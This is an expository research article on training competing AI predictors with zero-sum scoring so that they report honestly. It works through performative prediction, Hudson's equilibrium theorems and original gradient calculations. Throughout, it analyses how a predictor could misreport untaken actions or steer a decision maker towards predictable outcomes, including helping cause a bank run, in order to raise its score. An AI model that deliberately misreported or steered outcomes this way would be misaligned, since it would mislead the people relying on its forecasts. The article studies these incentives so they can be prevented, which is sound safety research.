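# Does gradient training of competing predictors reach the honest equilibrium?

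## Two predictors, one decision, and what training would have to achieve

Zero-sum competition is a proposed way to train artificial intelligence (AI) systems that make forecasts. Each system, called a predictor, reports probabilities for outcomes and is scored on accuracy. A decision maker, which can be a person or a program, reads the reports and chooses an action. If the reports influence that choice, a predictor can improve its score by forecasting better or by steering the decision towards an outcome that is easier to predict. The proposal is to train two or more predictors against each other, so that one's gain is the others' loss and steering the decision no longer improves a predictor's score.

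Interest in such methods comes from AI safety. Several research groups want to build systems that only answer questions, because these look less dangerous than systems that pursue goals. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe a design called Scientist AI, whose training never uses what happens after a prediction is released. They exclude this feedback because rewarding outputs for their effects selects for outputs that steer the world. Competition between predictors addresses the case where such feedback does get into training.

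### Scoring a forecast

A scoring rule turns a reported probability and an actual outcome into a number. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the outcome that occurred. A report of 0.8 scores log 0.8 = −0.223 if the event occurs and log 0.2 = −1.609 if it does not. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) points out that language models already train on this score with its sign reversed. The Brier score, which dates from 1950, is the squared difference between the report and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 or 0. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) treats both scores as penalties, so lower is better. The literature on competing predictors mostly reverses the sign, so higher is better.

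Both rules are strictly proper, meaning that the expected score is highest only when the reported probabilities are the true ones, provided the report does not affect the outcome. Under the Brier score, if the true probability is q and the report is p, the expected penalty is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The first term is zero only when p equals q. The second does not depend on the report. It is 0.25 for a coin toss, 0.09 for an event with a 90 percent chance, and zero for a certainty. A perfectly accurate forecaster therefore scores better on predictable events than on unpredictable ones, and the same is true under the log score. While q stays fixed, this does not change which report scores best.

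### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Often q does not stay fixed, because the prediction affects the outcome it predicts. This is called performative prediction. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a navigation system that names the fastest route away from a concert, and so many drivers take it that it jams. *Performative Prediction* (2023) traces the worry back to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who held that any economic forecast with enough authority would change the economy and so invalidate itself. Later scholars answered that an accurate forecast is still possible in principle if the outcome depends continuously on the forecast, because some forecast then equals the outcome it causes. Such a forecast is a fixed point.

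There may be several fixed points, where the announced probability matches the actual one. Oesterheld and colleagues imagine a newspaper whose AI announces the probability p that a bank will suffer a run, and readers who use that announcement to decide whether to withdraw their money. In their example, the actual chance of a run is p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9), which gives fixed points at 10, 60 and 90 percent. All three announcements are accurate, but the average log score is −0.325 for 10 and 90 percent and −0.673 for 60 percent. Some inaccurate announcements score even higher. The best is about 97 percent, which leads to a run with probability 94 percent and scores −0.252 on average. A predictor that maximised its score here would help to cause the run. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) raises the same difficulty for predictors in general, since a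 predictor can lower its loss by choosing among several self-fulfilling answers.

In other cases no accurate forecast exists. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes a hospital that gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of death exceeds 70 percent. One type of patient dies 90 percent of the time without the care and 20 percent of the time with it. A forecast of 90 percent is wrong because the hospital then gives the care, and a forecast of 20 percent is wrong because the hospital then withholds it. Training that keeps correcting the forecast moves it back and forth across the threshold. The forecast with the best expected score is exactly 70 percent, at which the hospital withholds the care and 90 percent of these patients die.

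### Conditional predictions, and a false report that pays

The obvious fix is to ask the predictor for two numbers, one for each action the hospital might take. These are conditional predictions, which give the probabilities of the outcomes if a particular action is taken. The forecast influences the outcome only through the action, so once the action is specified in enough detail, the forecast has no further influence on the outcome.

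The problem now lies in the choice between actions. The decision maker takes one action and sees only its outcome, so predictions about the other actions are never tested. Hudson illustrates this with an example from Othman and Sandholm, who set out the problem in 2010. A decision maker wants a good outcome, which has probability 0.5 under action 1 and 0.25 under action 2. The decision maker asks a single predictor about both actions, takes the one that looks better, and uses the log score to grade the prediction for that action alone.

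If the predictor reports the truth, 0.5 and 0.25, the decision maker takes action 1, and the predictor's expected log score is 0.5 log 0.5 + 0.5 log 0.5 = −0.693. If it instead reports 0.2 for action 1 and the truth for action 2, action 2 looks better, so the decision maker takes it. The predictor's expected score is then 0.25 log 0.25 + 0.75 log 0.75 = −0.562. The false report raises the expected score by 0.131, and nobody finds out that it was false, because nobody tries action 1. The same false report also lowers the expected Brier penalty, from 0.25 to 0.1875.

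Words such as "pays" and "incentive" mean that a different report would raise the expected score, which training pushes upwards. They do not imply that a predictor wants anything.

One way to avoid this problem is to change the decision rule, the procedure that turns predictions into a choice. The decision maker in the example uses a hard rule, always taking the action that looks best. A soft rule gives every action some probability, so every prediction is sometimes tested. But the decision maker must then sometimes take actions that look bad, and Hudson doubts that people can commit to this when an action looks bad enough.

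### Adding a rival

Hudson instead keeps the hard rule and adds a second predictor. Each predictor's zero-sum score is its ordinary score on the action taken, minus the average ordinary score of its rivals on the same action and outcome. With two predictors, this is the difference between their ordinary scores, so their zero-sum scores always add up to zero. The decision maker also needs a policy for disagreements. Under the optimistic rule, whose name comes from the paper's earlier version, Hudson (2024), the decision maker believes the more favourable prediction about each action.

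In the same two-action example, the rival now reports the truth about both actions, and the first predictor repeats its false report of 0.2 for action 1. The decision maker sees 0.2 and 0.5, believes 0.5, and still takes action 1. The false report's expected log score is 0.5 log 0.2 + 0.5 log 0.8 = −0.916, and the rival's is −0.693. The first predictor's expected score relative to the rival is therefore −0.223, whereas the true report would have earned zero.

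Exaggerating the worse action's prospects fails as well. If the first predictor reports 0.6 for action 2, the decision maker takes action 2, and the false report is scored against the outcome. The predictor's expected score is then −0.815 and its rival's is −0.562, a loss of 0.253. If some outside event instead forced the decision maker to take action 2 while both reports were true, both predictors would gain the 0.131 that a single predictor gained by changing the action, because action 2 is easier to forecast. The difference between their scores would still be zero.

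A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only its own strategy. The honest equilibrium is the one in which every predictor reports the true probabilities for every action. Hudson proves that truthful reports form an equilibrium under the zero-sum score and the optimistic rule, assuming all the predictors know the true probabilities. Other equilibria also exist. In the example, a predictor could report 0.1 for action 2 without lowering its score, since the decision maker takes action 1 either way.

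### What the gradient follows

Neural networks would have to reach an equilibrium through training. In gradient training, developers start a network with more or less random parameters, calculate the direction in which a small change to them would raise its score fastest, change them slightly in that direction, and repeat. With two predictors, each takes these steps to raise its own score while the other is changing too.

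When predictions affect outcomes, "the direction that raises the score" is ambiguous. Stop-gradient training improves a prediction while treating the action taken and the outcome distribution as fixed. Full-gradient training also accounts for how the prediction affects the action and, through it, the outcome. Treutlein and Hudson, in *stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, work out the difference for a single predictor of a single event. In the bank run, an announcement of 10 percent is accurate, so the stop-gradient is zero and training stops there. The full gradient of the log score is −0.88, because a lower announcement calms the readers and makes the outcome easier to predict. Full-gradient training therefore continues down to about 5.5 percent, where the real chance of a run is 8.6 percent. From an accurate announcement of 90 percent, it would climb to 97 percent, which makes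 the run nearly certain.

Stop-gradient training is the easier kind to program, but other procedures still favor reports for their effect on the world. Policy-gradient methods, which are standard in reinforcement learning, try out reports at random and make the ones that scored well more likely. This includes reports that scored well because they changed the outcome, so on average these methods follow the full gradient. Treutlein and Hudson add that a developer who tries many training set-ups and keeps the one with the best accumulated score is also selecting for influence, even if every run applies the stop-gradient correctly. Hudson mentions that a model may also learn to search among possible predictions for the one with the highest expected score.

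### What "converges" can mean

A report that two predictors converge when trained on the zero-sum score could mean that the current models settle down, which is last-iterate convergence, or only that their average over training does. Convergence on average is weaker, as a small game shows. One player controls a number x and earns xy, the other controls y and earns −xy, and the only equilibrium is x = y = 0. If both follow their gradients in tiny steps, the pair circles the equilibrium forever without getting any closer, although its average position over a long run approaches zero. With steps of size 0.1, the pair spirals outward, and its distance from the equilibrium doubles about every 140 steps.

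Much of the older theory is about averages. *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* (2026) recounts the long-known result that in zero-sum games the averages of no-regret algorithms approach a Nash equilibrium. (A no-regret algorithm does about as well in the long run as the best fixed strategy would have done in hindsight.) But a developer deploys the latest network, and would have to store old versions and combine their outputs to benefit from the average. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025) gives a similar reason for preferring last-iterate convergence, which is that it describes the decisions the learners actually make.

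Modified gradient methods do better in games like the one with x and y, and *Characterizing Nash Equilibria in Zero-Sum Games* (2025) names two that guarantee last-iterate convergence. The extragradient method takes a trial step, measures the gradient at the new point, and uses that gradient for the real step. Optimistic gradient descent, which is unrelated to the optimistic decision rule, gets a similar effect by extrapolating from the previous gradient. These guarantees are for bilinear games, in which each player's payoff is linear in its own choice when the other player's choice is fixed. The log score is nonlinear in the report, and a neural network produces the report, so the guarantees do not automatically carry over.

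Convergence can also depend on where training begins. Treutlein and Hudson prove that stop-gradient training reaches certain accurate predictions if it starts close enough to them. The bank run has two such predictions, 10 and 90 percent. Training moves away from the third accurate prediction, 60 percent, so a predictor that starts at 59 percent drifts down to 10, and one that starts at 61 percent drifts up to 90.

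Finally, training can settle at a point that is not an equilibrium. Training stops at any stationary point, meaning a state in which every gradient is zero. A gradient measures only the effect of small changes, whereas at an equilibrium no change of any size would help. *On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games* (2018) finds that even in zero-sum games, gradient training can settle at stable points that are not Nash equilibria, and that it can also cycle. Among games in general, some have Nash equilibria that training almost never reaches from a random start.

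The theorems about competing predictors concern only equilibria. Hudson restricts the analysis to equilibrium behaviour "without concern about the ease of computing equilibria". Training starts from the two networks' initial reports and moves in small steps, each of which depends on the rival's current report and the action the decision maker took. For example, if both networks begin by underrating action 1, a decision maker using a hard rule may never take it and so never expose the error. An equilibrium theorem cannot settle whether training ends with both predictors reporting 0.5 and 0.25, or for which decision rules and kinds of gradient it does.

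## What the equilibrium theorems prove

### Why one predictor is not enough

In 2010 Othman and Sandholm studied a single predictor and a decision maker with a hard decision rule. They proved that no symmetric scoring rule ensures that the predictor does best by reporting the truth about the best action, so that the decision maker takes it, and gains nothing by lying about the others. A scoring rule is symmetric if it treats all outcomes alike, as the log and Brier scores do.

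The reason is the same as in the two-action example. Whenever the best action is also the harder one to forecast, the predictor scores better by underrating it. In the hospital example, an accurate forecast has an expected log score of −0.500 if the hospital gives the care and −0.325 if it doesn't. As Hudson points out, the predictor therefore scores best by predicting 90 percent without the care and something above 90 percent with it, so the hospital withholds the care.

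An asymmetric rule can avoid the problem. Suppose a predictor reports the probability p of a good outcome, and earns 2p − p² if it occurs and −p² if it does not. If the true probability is q, the expected score is 2pq − p², which is highest at p = q, where it equals q². A truthful predictor therefore earns more when the decision maker takes the better action. But whoever writes the rule must specify in advance which outcomes are good and, if there are many, how good each one is. Hudson requires symmetry because specifying human preferences this way is a notoriously hard part of AI alignment.

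Another solution is a soft rule. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues) divides the score by the probability of the action taken. If the decision maker takes an action once in 1,000 decisions, the score for that action is multiplied by 1,000, so on average the predictor earns the same as if the decision maker had tried every action. The paper also proves that, in its setting, strict honesty about every action requires a soft rule, because nobody can test a report about an action that is never taken. But the possible payouts grow without limit as the smallest probability approaches zero.

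### The main theorem

Hudson's main theorem covers two or more predictors with the zero-sum score and a decision maker who combines a hard rule with the optimistic rule. In every equilibrium, the decision maker takes the truly best action, and every predictor reports the true probabilities for it. The proof is short for two predictors.

Both predictors have an expected score of zero in any equilibrium. Their scores add up to zero, and identical reports get identical scores whatever action the decision maker takes, so a predictor that copies its rival's whole report scores zero. A predictor with a negative expected score could therefore do better by copying, which rules out negative expected scores in equilibrium. Neither score can be positive, because the other would then be negative.

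It follows that, in equilibrium, neither predictor rates any action above the true value of the best action. If one did, the decision maker would take an action that at least one predictor overrates. The predictor with the less favourable report on that action, or either predictor if the reports are the same, could then switch to the truth. The action would not change, because the decision maker believes the more favourable report, and the truthful predictor would score above zero. In the two-action example, if both predictors report 0.6 for action 2, either can gain 0.253 in expected log score by reporting the true 0.25.

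Neither predictor can underrate the best action in equilibrium. If one does, the other can report the truth about that action. No other action then looks better, so the decision maker takes the best action and the truthful predictor scores above zero. For example, if both predictors report 0.2 for action 1 and 0.25 for action 2, the decision maker takes action 2 and both score zero. If one predictor switches to 0.5 for action 1, the decision maker takes action 1 instead, and that predictor gains 0.223.

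The honest equilibrium exists because no rival can outscore a truthful predictor on average, whatever action the decision maker takes. A truthful predictor's expected score is therefore never below zero, and no predictor can expect more than zero against a truthful rival.

Hudson also proves that, among symmetric scores, only zero-sum ones can provide this guarantee. Developers can still choose the underlying strictly proper score and add a term that depends only on the rivals' reports. If the rivals' scores were not subtracted, a predictor could again raise its score by steering towards predictable actions. Hudson concludes that incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise by accident. This conclusion concerns incentives and leaves open whether stop-gradient training, which does not reward steering, produces accurate reports.

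### How wrong a report about an untaken action can be

The theorem guarantees much less about the other actions. Nobody scores reports on actions that aren't taken, so a predictor can change them within limits without affecting its score, and each combination of these harmless errors is a separate equilibrium. The limits exist because a rival can exploit a large enough error by making that action look slightly better than the best one. The decision maker then takes it, and the rival gains the difference between the two predictors' scores.

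In the two-action example, a rival would have to report slightly more than 0.5 for action 2 to change the decision. The true chance is 0.25, so this report is false and helps the rival only if the other predictor's report is even worse. Under the Brier score, every report from 0 to 0.5 is at least as good as the rival's. Under the log score, a report of 0.1 is still at least as good, but one of 0.07 is not. The table gives the reports about action 2 that can occur in equilibrium when the true chance for action 1 is 0.5.

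| True chance for action 2 | Possible reports, log score | Possible reports, Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.40 to 0.50 | 0.40 to 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.08 to 0.50 | 0 to 0.50 |
| 0.05 | about 0.000001 to 0.50 | 0 to 0.50 |

Actions nearly as good as the best one therefore get fairly accurate reports, but a bad action can get almost any report that leaves it unattractive. The log score is stricter about zero probabilities, because assigning one to a possible outcome gives an expected score of minus infinity.

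Hudson describes a hard rule that removes this freedom. The decision maker takes an action on which the predictors disagree, if there is one, and otherwise takes the action that looks best. The only equilibrium is then for the predictors to be honest about every action. But even the slightest noise in the reports creates a disagreement, and the decision maker then chooses without regard to which action is best. Two networks in training would almost never agree exactly, so this rule is of little practical use.

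### When every action has some probability

Under a soft rule, honesty about all actions is the only equilibrium. Suppose a rival misreports even one action. A fully truthful predictor then has an expected score of at least zero on every action, and above zero on the misreported one. The decision maker sometimes takes that action, so the truthful predictor's overall expected score is positive. But expected scores in equilibrium are zero, so no predictor misreports in equilibrium. This argument does not require the decision maker to know the exact probability of each action and divide by it, as the method of Chen and colleagues does.

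Hudson extends the result, under some mild conditions, to decision makers that randomise only among actions they find acceptable. For example, a better report about an action must not remove it from consideration, and a worse report must not remove a different action. In equilibrium, the predictors then report truthfully on every action with a positive probability of being chosen, and the decision maker chooses each action with the same probability as if it knew the full truth.

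These proofs require only that the decision maker takes each action with positive probability, but the size of that probability matters for training. Reporting 0.1 instead of 0.25 for action 2 lowers a predictor's expected log score by 0.092 each time the decision maker takes that action. If this happens once in 1,000 decisions, the average loss is 0.00009 per decision. The honest equilibrium is still unique, but honest reports score only slightly better than nearby dishonest reports.

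### Averaging the predictions

A decision maker may not want to ignore the less favourable of two forecasts. Hudson proves that, with two predictors, a decision maker who averages the forecasts still takes the best action in every equilibrium, if their preferences satisfy a standard consistency condition. Anyone who maximises expected utility satisfies this condition.

The proof depends on one predictor being able to outweigh the other. Suppose the true chances are 0.9 for action 1 and 0.8 for action 2, and both predictors report 0.2 and 0.8. The averages favour action 2. One predictor can change its reports to 0.9 and 0, which moves the averages to 0.55 and 0.4. The decision maker switches to action 1, and the predictor gains 1.146 in expected log score. Its false report about action 2 does not lower its score, because the decision maker no longer takes that action.

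With three predictors that all report 0.2 for action 1 and 0.8 for action 2, no single predictor can do this. Even if one switched to 1 and 0, the averages would only move to 0.47 and 0.53, and the decision maker would still take action 2. All three predictors are honest about action 2 and score zero, so this is an equilibrium in which the decision maker takes the wrong action. Two of the three could break it by changing their reports together, and Hudson proves that averaging works for any number of predictors if groups can coordinate like this. The decision maker can also solve the problem by believing one predictor chosen at random. A predictor that reports honestly on both actions would then sometimes determine the action alone, and would gain whenever it did.

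### What the theorems assume

The theorems assume that every predictor knows the true probabilities. Without this assumption, honesty may not be the best reply. Suppose one predictor knows that the probabilities for actions 1 and 2 are 0.5 and 0.25, while its rival mistakenly reports 0.40 and 0.45. If the informed predictor tells the truth, the decision maker takes action 1, and the predictor expects to gain 0.020 relative to its rival. If it reports 0.3 for action 1 and the truth for action 2, the decision maker believes the rival's 0.45 and takes action 2. The informed predictor then expects to gain 0.086, because the rival's error is larger for that action.

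So each predictor again has an incentive to steer, now towards actions on which its rival predicts least accurately. Hudson lists unequal information as an open theoretical problem, though a less worrying one when both predictors are part of the same model. Unequal information also matters for networks that will eventually share all their knowledge, because early in training both are wrong about many things. Telling the truth still guarantees an expected score of at least zero, but training would push a predictor towards whatever scores best against its rival's current mistakes.

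Another assumption is that the list of actions is detailed enough. If the options are two restaurants, a forecast can still influence which dish the diner orders. Hudson's remedy is to list the actions in detail and search the list by halves. The decision maker asks for predictions about choosing from each half, keeps the better half and repeats, which takes ten rounds for 1,000 actions. But a prediction about one half depends on which action the later rounds will select from it, so honesty in the first round relies on equilibrium behaviour in every later round.

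Finally, the proofs assume that a predictor can switch to any report. They rule out bad states by letting a predictor jump from 0.2 to 0.5, or change two reports at once. Hudson leaves aside how predictors would find an equilibrium, on the grounds that honest reporting is always one.

One of the two researchers who first proposed the mechanism, in 2023, was willing to bet that truth-telling would arise in practice, because predictors have no incentive to lie about untaken actions and some incentive not to lie too much. Under a hard rule, though, the score doesn't penalize small errors about untaken actions, so it does nothing to correct them.

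### Why a unique equilibrium may not be reached

Gradient training can move away from an equilibrium even when that equilibrium is unique. In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails; one wins if the choices match and the other wins if they differ. The only equilibrium is for both to choose at random with equal probabilities. *Agentic Markets* (2025), a survey of learning in games, shows players who follow their gradients spiralling away from it. Matching pennies is another form of the earlier game of x and y. In the predictor game, while the action stays fixed, a predictor's expected score curves downwards on either side of the truth. This pulls its report back towards the truth, a helpful effect that matching pennies lacks.

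The survey also covers strict equilibria, in which any player who deviates alone does strictly worse. In games with finitely many options, gradient training with small enough steps reaches a strict equilibrium if it starts close enough. If it starts farther away, it may never get there, even if the game has only one strict equilibrium. The survey's counterexample adds a third option to matching pennies. If both players earn 1 when both take the third option, and a player who takes it alone loses 2, then the only strict equilibrium is for both to take it. Players who start out mostly playing heads and tails have no reason to move towards it, because each would lose by moving first.

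Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) report in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* that no known learning procedure both reaches an equilibrium in every game from every starting point and has steps that are easy to compute. If the steps are allowed to be hard to compute, picking an equilibrium and moving straight towards it works in almost all games, but this requires already knowing the equilibrium. For predictors, that would mean knowing the true probabilities before training. Biggar and colleagues note that there are convergence results for some special classes of games, including two-player zero-sum games with finitely many options. The lack of a general procedure is therefore not direct evidence that two competing predictors will fail to converge, but the special-case results do not cover neural networks that report continuous probabilities.

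When a single model follows the gradient of a fixed score, small enough steps keep raising that score, which rules out cycles. Part of the difficulty with several learners is that this argument generally doesn't apply. *On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games* emphasises that their combined updates are generally not the gradient of any single function.

The honest equilibrium is strict under a soft decision rule, because every false report carries some expected penalty, but not under a hard rule, because a predictor can change its report about an untaken action without penalty. However, the survey's result about strict equilibria applies only to games with finitely many options, and it guarantees convergence only from starting points near the equilibrium.

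## The gradients of the predictor game, worked out

Even if the honest equilibrium is unique, that does not determine which way training moves the reports. For two predictors, we can find the direction by differentiating the zero-sum score, using Hudson's definitions. The calculation below is original, not a published theorem, although published results support parts of it and limit others.

### Accuracy and steering

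Let p₁(a) and p₂(a) be the two predictors' reported probabilities of a good outcome if the decision maker takes action a, and let q(a) be the true probability. The decision maker takes action a with probability w(a), which depends on the reports. Write S(p, q) for the expected ordinary score of a report p when the truth is q. The first predictor's expected zero-sum score is then

V₁ = Σₐ w(a) · D(a), with D(a) = S(p₁(a), q(a)) − S(p₂(a), q(a)).

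D(a) is the score gap on action a. The second predictor's expected score is −V₁. A small change in the first predictor's report about some action b affects V₁ in two ways, so the gradient has two terms:

∂V₁/∂p₁(b) = w(b) · S′(p₁(b), q(b)) + Σₐ D(a) · ∂w(a)/∂p₁(b).

Here S′ is the slope of the score as the report changes. The first term, the accuracy term, always points towards the truth, and its strength is proportional to how often the decision maker takes action b. For the sign-reversed Brier score, this term equals −2w(b) times the error in the report. The second term, the steering term, moves the report in whichever direction makes the decision maker more likely to take actions on which the first predictor outscores its rival. Stop-gradient training keeps only the accuracy term, while full-gradient training uses both.

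The gradient for a single model splits the same way. *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model* (Izzo, Ying and Zou, 2021) divides it into one part that holds the data distribution fixed and another that accounts for the distribution's shift. Ordinary repeated retraining follows only the first part, and in a simple example from the paper it can settle only at twice the optimal parameter value.

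For a lone predictor, the steering term contains its whole score instead of a gap. In the earlier example, a good outcome has probability 0.5 under action 1 and 0.25 under action 2. If the decision maker uses a softmax with a temperature of 0.05, it chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(report/temperature), so under honest reports it takes action 2 in 0.67 percent of decisions. The expected Brier penalty is lower for action 2, so the steering term pushes the report on action 1 down and the report on action 2 up. A lone predictor that starts out honest and follows the full gradient ends up reporting 0 for action 1 and about 0.27 for action 2, and the decision maker then takes action 2 more than 99 percent of the time. Subtracting an honest rival's score makes both gaps zero, so the honest reports don't change.

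### Training against an exact copy

The simplest way to create a rival is to copy the predictor and freeze the copy while calculating the gradient. Without the freezing, the score and its gradient would be zero whatever the model did. The copy's reports are identical to the predictor's, so every D(a) is zero and the steering term vanishes. The remaining term, w(b) · S′, is exactly the stop-gradient update. This holds for any strictly proper score and any decision rule whose probabilities vary smoothly with the reports, however inaccurate the predictor is. Hudson calls this set-up "exact" and observes that its gradients nearly match those of training in which predictions cannot affect the choice.

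The cancellation also holds for each sample. The model and its copy receive the same score whatever action the decision maker takes and whatever happens next, so the difference between their scores is zero and gives a policy-gradient method nothing to reinforce. A developer can therefore remove the steering term without knowing how the reports influence the decision. The accuracy term still has to come from differentiating the score directly, because a method that used only the zero differences would learn nothing.

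If the developer updates the copy only every few hundred steps, though, the model moves away from it between updates, the gaps reopen, and some steering returns.

### Close to honesty

Two separately trained predictors will disagree, so their gaps are not exactly zero, but the gaps are very small near the truth. A strictly proper score peaks at the true probability and is flat there, so an error of size e lowers the expected score by an amount proportional to e². Under the Brier score, the gap is the rival's squared error minus the predictor's own. The accuracy term shrinks only in proportion to e, so when both predictors are close enough to the truth, it dominates and pulls each report straight back.

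"Close enough" depends on the temperature. Suppose the rival is honest and the decision maker applies the softmax to the mean of the two reports. When the first predictor's report on action 2 is 0.02 too low, the steering term opposes the accuracy term and is about a tenth as strong. The two terms are equally strong when the report is about 0.20 too low, which is four times the temperature. If the report is even lower, the full gradient moves it further from the truth, because making action 2 rarer improves the predictor's score more than slightly reducing the error would.

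Competing learners often fail to reach equilibrium because of rotation, in which each player's move changes the direction of the other's. The earlier game of x and y has only rotation, and after 1,000 simultaneous steps of size 0.1, the pair is about 145 times as far from the equilibrium as when it started. *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) proves that if the players take turns, so that y responds to the new x, the pair stays within a bounded distance of the equilibrium but does not converge to it.

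*Differentiable Game Mechanics* (Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2019) gives a way to measure rotation. It splits the matrix that records how each player's gradient changes with every parameter into a symmetric part, which acts like ordinary training on a single function, and an antisymmetric part, which causes rotation. The xy game has only the antisymmetric part. In the predictor game at the honest point, each report's gradient depends only on that report's error, so the matrix is diagonal, with entries −2w(b) under the Brier score, and has no antisymmetric part.

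A small inward pull like this can also make the xy game converge. If each player also has a penalty of 0.03 times the square of its own number, 1,000 of the same steps of 0.1 bring the pair to about 37 percent of its original distance from the equilibrium. In the predictor game, the curvature of the scoring rule provides this penalty.

The split depends on which parameters one uses, and real predictors adjust network weights rather than reports. *A geometric decomposition of finite games* (2024) raises this as a general problem with the method, and adds that one usually cannot write a game as the sum of a purely convergent game and a purely rotating one. The conclusion still holds at the honest point if each network can represent the truth about every action. All the slopes and gaps are zero there, so translating reports into weights introduces no interaction between two separate networks.

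A theorem in *The Landscape of the Proximal Point Method for Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization* (Grimmer, Lu and colleagues, 2020) confirms the local result for finite steps. It guarantees steady convergence from a nearby start if each player's payoff curves downward in that player's own choice throughout the neighbourhood. With the Brier score and a temperature of 0.05, the theorem permits steps of up to about 0.007. This limit is low because the theorem also covers games with rotation. There is no rotation near honesty, so steps of up to about 1 would work there. The neighbourhood is small, though. If the other reports are honest, the downward curvature disappears once the report on action 2 is about 0.06 too low.

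### From any starting point

The calculation covers every starting point in one case. Two predictors are scored with the Brier score, and the decision maker applies a soft rule to their mean report. Each predictor stores a separate, freely adjustable number for each action and follows the full gradient in very small steps.

Raising either predictor's report by a given amount changes the mean equally, and so changes the decision equally. One predictor's gain is also the other's loss. The two steering terms are therefore equal and opposite, and they cancel when one adds the two predictors' movements. If e(b) is the error in the mean report about action b, what remains is

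de(b)/dt = −2 · w(b) · e(b).

The mean moves steadily towards the truth for every action. It always stays between its starting value and the truth, so the soft rule keeps w(b) above some positive minimum, and the error shrinks to zero at least exponentially fast.

The predictors could still disagree while their mean is right. Let g(b) be the difference p₁(b) − p₂(b), and m(b) the mean report. The difference obeys

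dg(b)/dt = −2 · w(b) · g(b) − 2 · Σₐ e(a) · g(a) · ∂w(a)/∂m(b).

The first term shrinks the difference. The second term comes from steering and can widen the difference, but it contains the mean error e(a), which is going to zero. The first term therefore eventually dominates, and both predictors become honest whatever their initial reports.

Training can move an honest predictor away from the truth before bringing it back. Suppose both predictors are right about action 1, the second is also right about action 2, and the first reports 0.02 for action 2 instead of 0.25. The temperature is again 0.05. The second predictor scores better on action 2, so its steering term raises its report, which makes that action more likely. Its report climbs from 0.25 to about 0.39 before returning, while the first predictor's report dips to just under 0.01 before rising. Their mean approaches 0.25 throughout.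 With stop-gradient training, the second predictor would have stayed at 0.25 and the first would have climbed directly.

The argument works only for two predictors. With three, the steering terms still cancel in the mean, but the three errors can differ in size even when the mean is right, so steering can still affect the reports. Suppose the temperature is 0.02 and the reports on action 2 must lie between 0 and 1. If the three predictors report 0.41, 0.41 and 0, full-gradient training is stuck there, even though the game's only equilibrium is honest. The third predictor would score better if it jumped to the truth, but a small increase in its report would make the decision maker take action 2 more often while the predictor was still badly wrong about it.

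### Rarely taken actions

Every version of the calculation contains the factor w(b), so a prediction about an action improves only in proportion to how often the decision maker takes that action. With honest reports and a temperature of 0.05, the decision maker takes action 1 about 148 times as often as action 2, so a small error about action 2 shrinks about 148 times more slowly than one about action 1. With a step size of 0.1, halving an error takes about three steps for action 1 and more than 500 for action 2.

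A higher temperature speeds up the slow prediction, at the cost of worse decisions:

| Temperature | Decisions that take action 2 | Slowdown for action 2's prediction | Loss in chance of a good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 27% | 2.7 times | 6.7 percentage points |
| 0.10 | 7.6% | 12 times | 1.9 percentage points |
| 0.05 | 0.67% | 148 times | 0.17 percentage points |
| 0.02 | 0.0004% | 268,000 times | 0.0001 percentage points |

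The slowdown is the exponential of the difference between the two true probabilities divided by the temperature, so it grows without bound as the rule approaches a hard one. Hudson likewise points out that arbitrarily small probabilities require arbitrarily large amounts of data. The exact factor also depends on the score and on which parameters the network adjusts. For the log score at a temperature of 0.05, it is 111 if the parameters are the reports themselves and 198 if they are log-odds, which is closer to how networks usually produce probabilities.

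These figures describe small errors. For larger ones, the speed of correction depends heavily on the error's direction. Suppose the temperature is 0.05, the step size is 0.1, and both predictors are right about action 1. If both report 0.45 for action 2, the decision maker often takes that action, and the reports fall to 0.35 in fewer than 40 steps. If both instead report 0.05, the decision maker hardly ever takes action 2, and the reports need about 10,900 steps to reach 0.15. The two errors are equally large, but halving the underestimate takes roughly 300 times longer. Training under a soft rule will therefore tend to leave some actions underrated long after it has corrected the overrated ones.

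Chen and colleagues divide each score by the probability of the action taken, which removes the factor w(b). The first predictor's expected score becomes Σₐ D(a), a function of its own reports minus the same function of its rival's. Neither predictor's reports can then change the other's gradient, so steering disappears at any distance from honesty.

Games with this separable form are well understood. *Pure Saddle Points and Symmetric Relative Payoff Games* (Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper, 2010) shows that a symmetric zero-sum game, such as one in which each player earns its own payoff minus the rival's, is separable exactly when it is a potential game. In a potential game, a single function gives each player's gain from changing its own choice. A player's best choice in a separable game is the same against any opponent. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo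 and colleagues, 2019) calls these games transitive and notes that ordinary optimisation against a fixed opponent solves them. It also proves that every game in its symmetric zero-sum class is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. In the predictor game, a cyclic part can arise only because the reports influence which action the decision maker takes.

The division makes the update 149 times as large when the decision maker does take action 2, so steps of 0.1 would far overshoot the truth. To prevent this, the developer has to shrink the steps by about the same factor. Action 2's prediction then improves no faster per decision than it could have without the division, because it still depends on the same few observations.

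The guarantees are much weaker for games that are only close to separable. Candogan, Ozdaglar and Parrilo (2011), in *Dynamics in Near-Potential Games*, prove that several simple learning rules end up near approximate equilibria in games that are close to potential games. Their results apply only to games with finitely many options and do not cover gradient training. For one family of rules, the margin of error is the distance to the nearest potential game multiplied by the number of possible strategy combinations. If two predictors each report a whole percentage for each of two actions, there are about 104 million combinations, so the margin is too large to be useful unless the reports have almost no influence on the decision. The paper also gives a game in which a tiny change to one payoff turns convergence into an endless cycle.

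### What the calculation leaves out

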